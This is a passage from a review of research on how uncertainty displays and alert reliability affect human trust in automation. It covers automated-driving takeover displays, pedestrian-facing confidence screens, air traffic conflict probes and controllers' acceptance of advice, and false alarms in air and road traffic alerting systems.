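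The reliability display and the takeover request both improved takeovers compared with no display. When failures were predictable, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the takeover request. Drivers also put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness in predictable failures, regardless of the display condition.

This fits the heartbeat result. A continuous display works together with what the driver can see outside the car. When the displayed reliability drops, the driver looks up and sees the reason. If the road looks ordinary, the driver may go back to the tablet.

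The comparison also depends on how early the system can detect a problem. Experimenters can always trigger a takeover request 6 seconds before a failure because they planned the failure, but a real system can do so only if it detects the problem that early. A continuous display requires less advance warning because the system only has to detect that conditions have become worse, which makes it useful for faded lane markings or fog. Neither a takeover request nor a continuous display will help if the detector classifies a stopped lorry as open road with a high confidence score.

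### What people say after watching

In 2023 experiments, Colley and colleagues at Ulm University tested an augmented-reality display that drew coloured lines onto the driver's view of the road to show where the automated car and the vehicles around it were likely to go. Each line was blue near the vehicle, where the prediction was most certain, and turned red further ahead.

In their first study, 280 people watched a two-minute animated ride with one of 12 versions of the display or with none. The versions differed in shape, colour and transparency. Trust, perceived safety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any version and no display. People reported understanding the system better with versions without transparency. According to the paper's abstract, colour conveyed uncertainty best, but according to its discussion of this study, no version was clearly best. The choice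 of a coloured line was based partly on earlier research.

The second study used video from a real test vehicle and a real prediction network. For each surrounding vehicle, the network predicted six possible paths over the next three seconds, each with a probability. To avoid clutter, the display showed only the most likely path, so viewers could not see whether a car that would probably drive straight might also turn across the road.

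The 238 participants saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 with the planned path and 3.41 without it. Predicted paths of other vehicles led to better ratings of the car's steering and speed control, though a human had driven the car during the recording. Mental workload did not differ significantly. According to the abstract, perceived safety also improved, but the reported tests for that were not significant.

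These results are weak evidence about the effect of showing uncertainty, because every path in the second study had the blue-to-red colouring. People may have liked seeing the car's planned path and ignored the colours. A test of the uncertainty display would need a group that saw the same paths in one plain colour. One participant did say that the colouring made them doubt whether the car could handle the driving. That doubt could be helpful or harmful, depending on how well the car could drive.

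Jansen and colleagues studied repeated exposure by showing fifty people in the United States an eight-minute drive through Ulm every morning and evening for three days. One neural network coloured in the vehicles, people and traffic signs it recognised, and another controlled an icon above each pedestrian that indicated whether the person was about to cross. The overlays did not include confidence scores, so people saw the system's uncertainty through its mistakes, such as a missed cyclist or an icon that kept changing.

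Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety also rose, while mental workload did not change significantly. Jansen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the overlays, but because every participant saw them, six uneventful rides could have increased trust without any display. The stable workload shows only that the overlays did not become noticeably easier or harder to use over the three days, not that they were effortless.

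Half of the participants wrote comments, and ten of these 25 complained about errors. One reported that the system had marked a statue as a person, and another that it had missed several people at a bus stop. Nine commenters found the colours or flickering icons distracting, and one of them reported headaches. Several said that the errors were worse at night. Yet average ratings were slightly better after the evening drives than after the morning ones, perhaps because the evening drive always came second. If the system did perform worse in the dark, the evening ratings should have been worse.

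Pedestrians also have to decide whether to rely on an automated car, although they are not operators because they cannot overrule it. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), by Luo, Yu and colleagues, 26 people wearing virtual-reality headsets crossed a street at night in front of an approaching car. In two of the four conditions, a screen on the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car braked unevenly to suggest hesitation, more strongly when its confidence was low. The car always stopped, but participants did not know it would.

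People felt safer and trusted the car more when its confidence was high. They also preferred the car that showed its confidence on a screen to the one that braked unevenly. However, the car with the screen also braked smoothly, which may partly explain this preference. The experiment did not include a car that braked smoothly without showing its confidence, so it cannot establish whether showing uncertainty is better than not showing it.

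In interviews after the crossings, seven participants said they took the percentage as the car's confidence or certainty and six as how accurately it had detected them, but four thought it was the battery level. Luo and colleagues had not explained the display beforehand, and pedestrians on a real street might not get an explanation either. Some participants said they would not cross until the number reached 100%. A well-calibrated system would almost never show 100%, so a pedestrian who waited for it would keep waiting in front of cars that had stopped for them.

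### Scripted uncertainty and real errors

The experiments differ in where the displayed uncertainty came from and in whether people could act on it.

| Study | Display | What determined it | Could people act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Uncertain face | Situations in the simulation | Yes, by taking over |
| Helldin and colleagues | Seven bars | Simulated snow | Yes, by taking over |
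| Kunze and colleagues | Heartbeat and number | Visibility in simulated fog | Yes, by taking over |
| Hopkins | Reliability level | Levels set before and after each failure | Yes, by taking over |
| Colley and colleagues, animation | Coloured paths | The known route and speed | No |
| Colley and colleagues, real video | Coloured paths | A real prediction network | No |
| Jansen and colleagues | Coloured objects and icons | Two real neural networks | No |
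| Luo and colleagues | 90% or 20% | The experimenters | Yes, by choosing when to cross |

The experimenters scripted the uncertainty in every experiment where people could act, and people could only watch in the two experiments where the uncertainty came from real networks. So none of the experiments shows what drivers do when they can take over and the display has the faults of a real perception system.

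Scripting is a sensible way to begin, because it gives every driver the same emergency at the same moment. But it also allows the display to be right whenever the car fails. In the heartbeat experiment, the car failed while its displayed uncertainty was at its highest. No driver met a stopped vehicle while the display showed a calm heart rate of 50, as would happen if the car made a confident detection error. The laboratory experiments suggest that drivers would then be less careful than without a display, and that a few such errors would make them doubt later readings that were correct.

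Some errors would not appear on the display, because a detector gives no score to the people it misses, and it may miss many at night. A displayed heart rate based on the scores of detected objects could stay low on a dark road because the detector had missed the pedestrians who should have raised it. Linking the display directly to darkness or fog, as the simulator did, would be cruder but would avoid this problem.

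Real scores also change much faster than the heartbeat, which stayed at its highest level for 40 seconds before the takeover request. Jansen and colleagues removed near-duplicate detections to reduce flicker, but people still complained about it. A designer could smooth the display further by averaging the score over the last two seconds, but the display would then lag behind the detector by about one second. That delay is acceptable for fog, but it is a large part of the time available when a child runs into the road.

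A simulator study could combine the two approaches by replaying recorded scenes with a real detector's scores for them, including its errors, while letting drivers take over. Colley and colleagues add that properly testing trust calibration requires measuring what the automation can do and comparing several levels of ability.

### When the car is driving well

An uncertainty display can also make people distrust a car that can handle the situation. The 20% in the pedestrian experiment is an extreme example, because the car detected the pedestrian and stopped every time. Participants who trusted it less were responding reasonably to a number that was far too low. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as either bars or percentages reduced trust and lengthened interactions, compared with no uncertainty display.

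Whether that loss matters depends on what drivers do in response. Looking up from a tablet for ten seconds loses them little, even if the car was in no difficulty, but repeatedly taking over on a motorway gives up most of the benefit of the automation and adds a change of control each time, which carries some risk. The heartbeat mainly prompted drivers to look up more, which is one reason to count its result as favourable despite the added effort.

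The balance will change when failures are rare. In the heartbeat experiment, the failure came within a single 20-minute drive. Suppose instead that a driver uses the automation for 10,000 minutes a year, a little over three hours a week. Fog, snow or poor markings raise the displayed uncertainty for 500 of those minutes, and the automation fails once, during one of those 500. The display correctly showed high uncertainty during the only failure, but the other 499 minutes of high uncertainty passed without one.

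Looking up is still worthwhile at those odds under the cost rule for alerts. But drivers may stop doing it, just as Manzey's participants ignored more alarms when their other task became demanding. A light strip or vibrating seat would make the signal easier to notice, but it would not give drivers any more reason to respond after months in which nothing had happened. The longest of these experiments lasted only three days, and trust kept rising during it while the overlays still had visible mistakes.

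## Simulations with air traffic controllers and road traffic operators

In the driving experiments, people had seconds to respond to a display. Air traffic controllers often have minutes, because a conflict probe can warn them up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. This gives controllers time to check the alert, but a prediction made that early is much less certain.

### How a conflict probe turns uncertainty into an alert

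A conflict probe calculates each aircraft's future path from its position, its flight plan, the wind forecast and a model of how that type of aircraft flies. It then looks for pairs that will be too close together. Under radar control, aircraft at similar heights must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. A conventional probe produces one path for each aircraft, with no range of error around it.

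Any error in predicted speed causes an error in position that grows with time. An airliner at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute. If the tailwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, the aircraft will be 0.8 miles ahead of its predicted position after 5 minutes and 3.3 miles ahead after 20. Pilots add to the uncertainty because they take time to carry out instructions. With an average delay of 17 seconds before a turn shows on radar, the aircraft flies another 2.1 miles on its old heading.

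Suppose that errors in the predicted closest distance between two aircraft follow a normal distribution, and that its standard deviation $\sigma$ grows by 10 nautical miles per hour. If the probe predicts a closest distance of $d$ miles, the chance that the aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-5-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table gives this chance for three predictions.

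| Predicted closest distance | Probe's output | Chance of a conflict, 5 minutes ahead | Chance of a conflict, 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | Alert | 88% | 61% |
| 7 miles | Silence | 0.8% | 27% |
| 10 miles | Silence | Under 0.1% | 7% |

With a threshold of 5 miles, the probe gives the same output at 5 minutes as at 20. But the 20-minute alert is false 39% of the time, and the probe gives no alert at 7 miles, even though the chance of a conflict is 27%.

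Controllers can reduce the uncertainty by waiting, but acting later requires a larger manoeuvre. Moving an aircraft 5 miles sideways takes a turn of less than 3 degrees fifteen minutes before the paths cross, and about 10 degrees four minutes before. A controller who waits a few minutes before acting on an early alert may therefore be reasonably accepting a larger turn in exchange for a better forecast.

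### A display of uncertain conflict areas

*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* (Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, German Aerospace Center, 2025) proposes showing the uncertainty of predicted conflicts on the controller's map. The software simulates the same encounter many times, each time with different winds, aircraft speeds and pilot delays. It reports the share of simulations that end in a conflict as the probability of a conflict. The map marks areas with a probability above 90% in red, between 40% and 90% in orange, and below 40% in green.

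Under this scheme, the 27% conflict in the table would appear in green. Several people who tried the display objected that green suggests safety, and three of the ten gave the colour coding only 3 to 5 points out of 10. Nöhren and colleagues describe the two cut-offs as assumptions that users can adjust. Weighing the harm of false alerts against that of missed conflicts would put the lower cut-off far below 40%, since a needless early turn does little harm compared with a missed conflict. A second window, which shows heights over time, marks every conflict with a red bar whatever its probability, so the same conflict could be green on the map and red in that window.

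The software surrounds each aircraft with a protected zone 2.5 miles in radius, so two zones touch when the aircraft are 5 miles apart. It then enlarges the zones to allow for wind, manoeuvres and the turbulence behind heavy aircraft. A stated probability of 90% means that the enlarged zones overlapped in nine out of ten simulations, which can happen while the aircraft are still more than 5 miles apart. The evaluation did not compare these probabilities with what the aircraft went on to do, so it gives no evidence that the model is calibrated.

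The study also provides little evidence about controllers. Eight of the ten participants were air traffic researchers and two were master's students. Two of the researchers had controller qualifications, and one of them still worked as a controller. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, participants watched a presentation and a demonstration, explored example conflicts and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the concept 8.2 out of 10 on average and the maps 8.9, but nobody had to control traffic with the display. The display also took more than 10 seconds to update the conflict areas, which participants saw as a serious obstacle to prompt decisions.

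### Working with poor forecasts

*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) analyses how air traffic controllers used advice from automation that worked with faulty data and did not show how faulty the data were. In a NASA simulation in January 2013, retired controllers guided arrivals towards Atlanta, aiming to get each aircraft to a fixed point within about 20 seconds of its scheduled time. They could request a speed from the automation that would achieve this. Beside each aircraft, the screen showed how early or late the automation predicted it would be.

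The researchers combined errors in the wind forecast with errors in the predicted start of each aircraft's descent. Controllers worked two 55-minute runs with each of six combinations, which ranged from no errors to large errors of both kinds. The displayed delays agreed with the controllers' own sense of an aircraft's position and speed when the data were good, but stopped making sense when the data were bad. This mismatch was the controllers' only indication that the advice had become less reliable.

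Hunt contrasts this design with Rovira and Parasuraman's 2010 study of conflict detection, in which the automation's errors were misses and false alarms. A speed recommendation can be slightly wrong and still useful. A controller who thinks 270 knots is a little fast can issue 260, relying on the advice in part. Hunt therefore measured the difference between the speed the automation advised and the speed the controller issued.

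In two of the six conditions, the size of this change was related to the delay on the screen. Both conditions had realistic errors in the descent predictions, with moderate wind errors in one and large wind errors in the other. Hunt concludes that controllers paid closer attention to the automation's output in those conditions and otherwise followed their own habits. If so, the controllers' reliance had what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

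The evidence for this is thin. The relation did not appear when both kinds of error were large, which is when controllers had most reason to adjust the advice. A relation between the delay and the change also does not show that the changes were improvements. The analysis covers only three controllers. A fourth stopped asking for speed advice after the second run and later said it was "jumping all over the place", even when the researchers had introduced no errors. Hunt treats this as disuse of a good tool and left the controller's data out. This removed what may have been the clearest case of under-reliance, though the controller may instead have noticed a real instability in the advice.

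After each run, the controllers rated how much they agreed with statements such as that the automation was reliable or that it made them suspicious. Agreement with the positive statements exceeded agreement with the negative ones by an average of 3.9 points on a seven-point scale, and error condition had no significant overall effect on the ratings. Hunt takes this as a sign that the controllers' underlying trust stayed stable while their reliance changed. However, the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated each controller's answers to different statements as if they came from different people. The ratings also came from only three experienced controllers, who kept the traffic in order throughout, so they can't show whether trust generally stays stable when forecasts get worse.

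Training may help operators match their trust more closely to a system's accuracy. Hunt describes a 2003 experiment by Masalonis and Parasuraman in which some participants learned to expect errors from a conflict detection aid and learned where those errors might come from. These participants reported high trust when the aid was reliable and low trust when it was not.

### Controllers who reject their own solutions

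Some newer systems warn controllers of a conflict between aircraft and also recommend how to resolve it. A controller may reject the recommendation because it seems unsafe, or because they would rather resolve the conflict another way. In a 2014 experiment, Hilburn, Westin and Borst tried to remove the second reason. They recorded how 16 controllers solved simulated conflicts and later presented each controller's own solutions as automated advice, in traffic the controllers would not recognise. Controllers accepted this advice more often than a colleague's different solution and responded to it faster, but they still rejected it in 25% of cases.

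In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied why controllers sometimes reject automated advice, using 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. They considered three explanations: controllers might not always solve the same conflict the same way, they might be biased against automation, or the display might not show them why the advice made sense.

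To test consistency, the researchers had each of the 14 controllers solve the same conflict four times, with other traffic situations in between. In the conflict, the paths of two aircraft crossed at a right angle. Only six controllers consistently gave instructions to just one of the aircraft, and three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. The controllers looked more consistent when the researchers compared only whether the aircraft instructed first passed behind or in front of the other. Seven controllers preferred behind, four preferred in front, and three did each twice.

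Variation of this kind could account for much of the original result. If a controller solves a conflict the same way three times out of four, advice that always copied this solution would differ from what the controller wanted to do in 25% of cases. The controller would seem to be rejecting their own judgement when they had made a different, equally safe choice. Westin and colleagues also note that the original experiment may have defined a controller's style wrongly. A controller who always sends the first aircraft behind the second, whichever aircraft that is, may not recognise advice that always turns the same aircraft as matching their own style.

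The test of bias against automation was too small to be conclusive. Five experienced controllers received 20 recommendations, some labelled as coming from a controller and others from automation, and accepted 19 of them. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, though the solutions were identical. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so the 95% acceptance rate is weak evidence of trust.

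The nine trainees tested two displays, one of which showed safe and unsafe headings over an aircraft's whole range of speeds. They found the reason for the advice easier to see on that display, but they did not accept more of the advice when using it. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Personal advice and explanations

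A larger study from 2022, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they dealt with two of these conflicts again, with three kinds of advice. Personal advice matched the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from a program designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

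The advice also came with three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also gave a written reason that included the distance the advice was meant to keep between the aircraft.

Controllers did not consistently prefer personal advice, as the table shows.

| Conflict | Distance aimed for by the optimised advice | Agreement ratings |
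|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 miles | Optimised advice highest |
| Italy, second | 7.7 miles | Depended on the amount of explanation |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised |

One reason is that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, too few to train a reliable network, so they looked for patterns in the solutions instead. But most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the first Italian conflict, when the display showed only the heading line, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the personal advice.

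More explanation did not make controllers more willing to accept advice, and the ratings tended slightly towards less willingness. Westin and colleagues suggest that explanations made it easier for controllers to see when they disagreed with the advice. In the second Italian conflict, they compared the nine controllers whose usual separation distance was closest to the optimised advice with the other nine. With the fullest explanation, the first group typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the second typically changed it by 2.6 miles. The groups are small and the researchers made many such comparisons, so a single difference could be due to chance, but the pattern recurred in several measures.

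This is a reason not to judge an explanation by how much advice people accept afterwards. A controller who learns that the advice aims for a distance of 10.5 miles but considers 7 enough has understood the advice and may well change it. If the explanation were judged by acceptance rate, that change would count as a failure.

### Heat maps, storyboards and brain activity

In a French study, experienced controllers were also sceptical of explanations. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students at the end of their initial training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, then repeatedly keeps mostly the best and alters and recombines them. It scored each set on the duration of any conflicts, the length of the paths and the number of turns.

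Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. The first display showed only the recommended paths and instructions. The second added a heat map of the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored, and the third used a storyboard to show the solution step by step, with alternatives. Participants rated the first display as significantly more acceptable than either of the others. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, but students trusted the advice more than experts did.

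All 11 experts said afterwards that they preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. They also objected to the advice itself. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, while experienced controllers sometimes move several to avoid delaying one flight too much. One controller was reluctant to use any solution but his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if someone else's went wrong. This is a sound reason to reject even advice that is probably correct, because a controller who has worked out a plan knows what to change if a pilot responds late, but may not know this for a plan the algorithm supplied.

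Participants found the advice of little use for conflicts between two aircraft, which they could easily solve themselves. They expected it to help more with three or more aircraft or under a heavy workload. However, the displays with explanations took longest to read in those situations, and the heat map could cover other information on the radar screen. Hurter and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations in training and planning, and leaving them out when a controller has to decide quickly.

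In a later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) drew a more favourable conclusion about the heat map, based on brain activity. Their 21 participants appear to be the same as in the earlier work, so the results are not independent confirmation. They estimated mental workload from scalp electrodes, dividing the strength of slow (theta) waves at the front of the head by that of faster (alpha) waves towards the back. Workload was significantly lower with the heat map than with the plain display, and the effect was similar for experts and students. But the type of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the measure. Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the advice easier to understand or that people examined it less closely, and the workload results don't show which.

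Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map. The earlier paper found the opposite, apparently using the same two questions about whether participants liked the interface and whether they would like to use it in future. In the later paper's summary of the interviews, experts still favoured the plain display. Until someone resolves this conflict, the claim that heat maps make controllers more willing to use such advice has little support. Both papers report that students were more open to the tools than experts were.

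### Doubt about the advice or disagreement about method

Controllers in these studies of conflict advice were never shown how likely the advice was to be right, so the results cannot separate hesitation caused by unclear confidence from hesitation caused by disagreement about method. They do suggest that controllers would still disagree with some advice even if they had a perfect confidence score. In the Swedish experiment of 2015, the researchers told trainees that every recommendation would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and the trainees still rejected 10 of 36. Some trainees may not have believed this, but doubts about safety probably don't explain all ten rejections.

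The separation distances in the 2022 study are harder to interpret, because controllers may ask for more space to allow for an uncertain forecast. In the illustration above, planning for 10 miles instead of 7 cuts the chance of a conflict 20 minutes later from 27% to 7%. An apparent difference in style can therefore be a response to uncertainty that the display does not show. In the second Swedish conflict, however, controllers mostly reduced the distance that the optimised advice aimed for, whereas doubt about the forecast would have led them to increase it.

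The French experts said they needed to know more about how the algorithm worked before they could trust it. Showing a confidence percentage beside each solution would meet only part of that need. A controller who reads "95% likely to keep the aircraft apart" learns that the plan should be safe, but not whether it delays one flight too much or leaves room to recover. The percentage also wouldn't help the controller choose between two solutions that both deserve 95%.

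An experiment could separate the two causes by varying them independently. Controllers would receive advice that did or did not match the solution they had just drawn, with accurate confidence scores that were sometimes high and sometimes low. If they rejected matching advice mainly when its score was low, the score would be influencing them. If they rejected advice that differed from their solution equally often at every score, better calibration would do little to change their decisions. The experiment would also need to include wrong advice, since a high acceptance rate is desirable only when the advice is good.

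### Road traffic operators and a detector with many false alarms

Road traffic operators usually have to check whether an incident detector is right that a vehicle has stopped or that traffic has suddenly slowed, which is a simpler question than whether they agree with a plan. In an experiment in Georgia Tech's traffic management centre simulator, operators performed better with a detector that caught many incidents quickly, even though it also gave many false alarms.

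An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose ten incidents occur during a shift. A sensitive detector finds nine of them after an average of one minute and gives 40 false alarms. A cautious detector finds six after an average of four minutes and gives five false alarms. Operators need 20 seconds to check each alarm by camera and learn of a missed incident from a phone call after 15 minutes.

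Operators spend about 16 minutes of the shift checking 49 alarms with the sensitive detector, and about 4 minutes checking 11 with the cautious one. But the ten incidents go unnoticed for a total of 24 minutes with the sensitive detector and 84 minutes with the cautious one. The sensitive detector therefore adds 12 minutes of checking, but reduces the time that other drivers have no warning of a stopped vehicle by an hour.

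Checking works well for road traffic operators because a reported incident has already happened. A camera can show within seconds whether a lorry is standing in the lane. Air traffic controllers deal with predicted conflicts, and looking at the radar earlier than necessary may not settle whether a conflict will occur.

The advantage depends on operators having cameras and spare time. If the sensitive detector gave 400 false alarms instead of 40, checking them would take more than two hours of the shift, and operators would probably start to skip some. On a road without cameras, each check might mean sending a patrol. A confidence score would be more useful there, because operators would have to choose which alarms to investigate first.

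## Records of systems in daily use

Air traffic control centres store radar tracks and radio calls, so researchers can see how a controller responded to a real alert. These records show trained staff doing their normal work with real aircraft. Unlike in a simulation, researchers cannot control how often the alerts are false or repeat the same traffic without alerts. The air traffic alerts described here come from fixed rules and carry no confidence score.

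### Conflict alerts at five US centres

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) is the most direct field test of the cry-wolf effect. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US centres that handle aircraft between airports. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft lost separation (came closer than the rules allow).

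Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no pattern of more late or missing responses to true alerts at centres with more false alerts, which would be expected if false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system. They also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation. These figures are from their conference paper. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), has slightly different totals, with about 495 alerts, 45% of them false.

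The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent, but they also noted that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which makes the conclusion harder to interpret. A controller who has already turned an aircraft when the alert sounds isn't responding to the alert. If every controller worked this way, one who trusted the alerts completely and one who ignored them would produce the same radar tracks. Their tracks would differ only when they had overlooked a conflict and the alert was their first sign of it, and there may be few such cases among the roughly 263 true alerts.

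Five centres are also very few to compare. A correlation between a centre's false alert rate and its response rate would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.7, which is strong, a comparison of five centres would fail to detect it roughly three times in four. The rates are also imprecise. If the true alerts were spread evenly, each centre would have about 53, and a non-response rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

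The centres also differ in other ways. Heavy crossing traffic could produce more false alerts and also make controllers watch more closely, which would hide any harm from the false alerts. The comparison also can't detect a cry-wolf effect that is equally strong at all five centres, because it includes no centre with reliable alerts.

In the laboratory, few of Manzey's participants still responded to nearly every alarm once only half were true. About half of the controllers' conflict alerts were true, but the radar tracks show no sign of a similar collapse in responses. One likely reason is that controllers can check an alert on the radar screen, while Manzey's participants had no way to check an alarm.

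### Counting nuisance alerts

Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched voice recordings with the times of 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low. The alerts came from five en route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

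Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route conflict alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. They did not respond to 91% of the en route low-altitude warnings and 61% of the terminal ones. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must already have dealt with the situation or it had resolved itself.

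From these results, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts or unnecessary. The estimate seems to combine alerts that got no response (62% en route and 44% in terminal facilities) with alerts that came after the controller had acted (two thirds of the remainder), which gives 87% en route and 81% in terminal facilities. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a shorter paper published a year later by the same researchers, classes only the 62% and 44% as unnecessary. A nuisance rate for US conflict alerts is therefore hard to interpret without the definition behind it.

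The FAA's sample may also overlap with that of Wickens and colleagues. Both include five en route centres, and Wickens commented on the FAA team's data analysis. It is therefore safer not to treat the two studies as independent evidence. Their percentages probably differ more because of their definitions than because of the alerts themselves.

Neither version of the FAA count can show whether controllers had begun to ignore the system, because both classify alerts as unnecessary based on what controllers did. FAA rules require controllers to evaluate the reason for an alert without delay and take appropriate action. A controller who studied the two aircraft for five seconds and saw no danger followed that rule, but the recording would show no response, just as it would if the controller had never looked up.

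None of the alerts without a response led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of separation or similar breach. However, only about 270 to 375 of the 607 conflict alerts got no response, depending on how the alerts divide between the two kinds of facility. With zero errors in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about one in 100. An accident such as the Washington collision of January 2025 is far too rare to expect in such a sample.

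Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend three changes. Controllers could snooze an alert, which would return if the situation met further criteria. Software designers could measure how quickly controllers identify and resolve a conflict, and use that to set how far ahead the software checks for conflicts. The alert could also become more conspicuous as the situation becomes more urgent. The graded alarms tested in laboratories instead show how likely a danger is. Two aircraft can be one minute apart with only a small chance of a conflict, and an alert graded by urgency alone would make that conflict look likely.

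### 315 alerts over West Africa

A conflict alert system in West Africa had a far higher share of false alerts than any of the US systems. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) covers all 315 short-term conflict alerts that the system, which monitors upper airspace, produced between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each alert and found that only two were true. So 99.4% were false, although the paper's summary gives 99.9% and its results section gives 99.99%.

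| Aircraft involved | Alerts | True alerts | Cause given for the false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0 | Two false positions close together |
| One | 229 | 0 | One aircraft tracked as two |
| Two | 57 | 2 | Flight record closed before the aircraft had left |

Most of the false alerts came from a fault in combining sensor data. Radar updates an aircraft's position every 5 to 12 seconds, while the aircraft broadcasts its own position every second. When the software failed to merge the two positions, it treated them as separate aircraft at the same height with no distance between them, and raised an alert. Diack and colleagues attribute the 55 false alerts that did involve two aircraft to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage. The software then raised an alert against incoming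 traffic even when the two aircraft were safely separated.

A controller who knows about the double tracks can probably recognise one at a glance, because two labels sit on the same position. This makes the alert easier to dismiss safely than one would expect from its record. In an example from alarm theory, a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless response, so an operator who can't check should respond only if more than 1% of alerts are true. Here 0.6% were. But if a glance is only a tenth as bad as a needless response, it is worthwhile whenever more than 0.1% of alerts are true. The best habit is therefore to look at every alert, although most will need no further response.

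In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed the alert before acknowledging it. The other seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen controllers said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The system produced only about one alert a day for the whole airspace, so the complaint about workload is probably more about the interruption than the total time. The survey relied on the controllers' own descriptions of their habits, and the question on behaviour offered only two answers.

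No incident occurred during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts themselves, helped by other tools that were accurate, such as a conflict probe based on flight plans. There were only two true alerts, too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond to real ones. A better test would compare how the same controllers handle alerts before and after the fault is repaired.

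### Why road control rooms switched detectors off

The Federal Highway Administration's *Effectiveness of TMC AI Applications in Case Studies* (2022), which describes work done in 2020, reviews earlier studies of automatic incident detection in US traffic management centres. These studies found that many centres disabled or ignored the software because of false alarms, and because an algorithm tuned for one highway often worked badly on another. Many centres still depended on staff watching camera screens.

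Much of the older software used fixed rules. One well-known algorithm compares how long vehicles occupy the road above two neighbouring sensors, and reports an incident when the difference exceeds preset thresholds. Ordinary rush-hour queues can also exceed them and cause a false alarm. This may waste more than the time it takes to check a screen, since a centre may send a response team to an incident that doesn't exist.

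A nationwide survey cited in the federal report found that centres would accept no more than ten false alarms a day, a limit many algorithms could not meet. For example, software that checks 500 detection sites once a minute makes 720,000 checks a day, so the limit allows only one false alarm in every 72,000 checks. The Federal Highway Administration tested a neural network that produced fewer false alarms than older methods, but only in simulated traffic.

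Switching a detector off is the clearest sign of disuse in these records, and it can be a sensible decision. A centre with good cameras and plenty of calls from drivers may lose little by doing so. The loss would be greatest on quiet roads at night, where nobody is likely to report a stopped vehicle.

### Confidence values for video alarms on I-475

*Detection Technology Testbed on I-475* (Guin, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial near Macon, Georgia, to find a middle course between investigating every alarm and switching them all off. Software analysed pictures from roadside cameras and raised an alarm for stopped or slow vehicles, congestion, pedestrians and wrong-way vehicles. The researchers reviewed videos and images for all 10,125 alarms the software produced in 91 days of 2018.

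About 12% of the alarms could not be confirmed, and another 2.6% placed the incident in the wrong lane. Some false alarms came from moving leaves or a camera that had shifted. At night, headlights reflected from a barrier wall could look like a vehicle driving the wrong way. If all the unconfirmed alarms were false, there were about 13 false alarms a day, already above the limit of ten from the national survey.

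Guin and colleagues considered the true alarms a bigger problem. Most were for incidents, such as a car parked on the shoulder, that hardly affected traffic or safety. The system raised about 111 alarms a day. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take an operator 37 minutes, which is manageable for one stretch of motorway. Twenty similar stretches would need more than 12 hours of checking a day.

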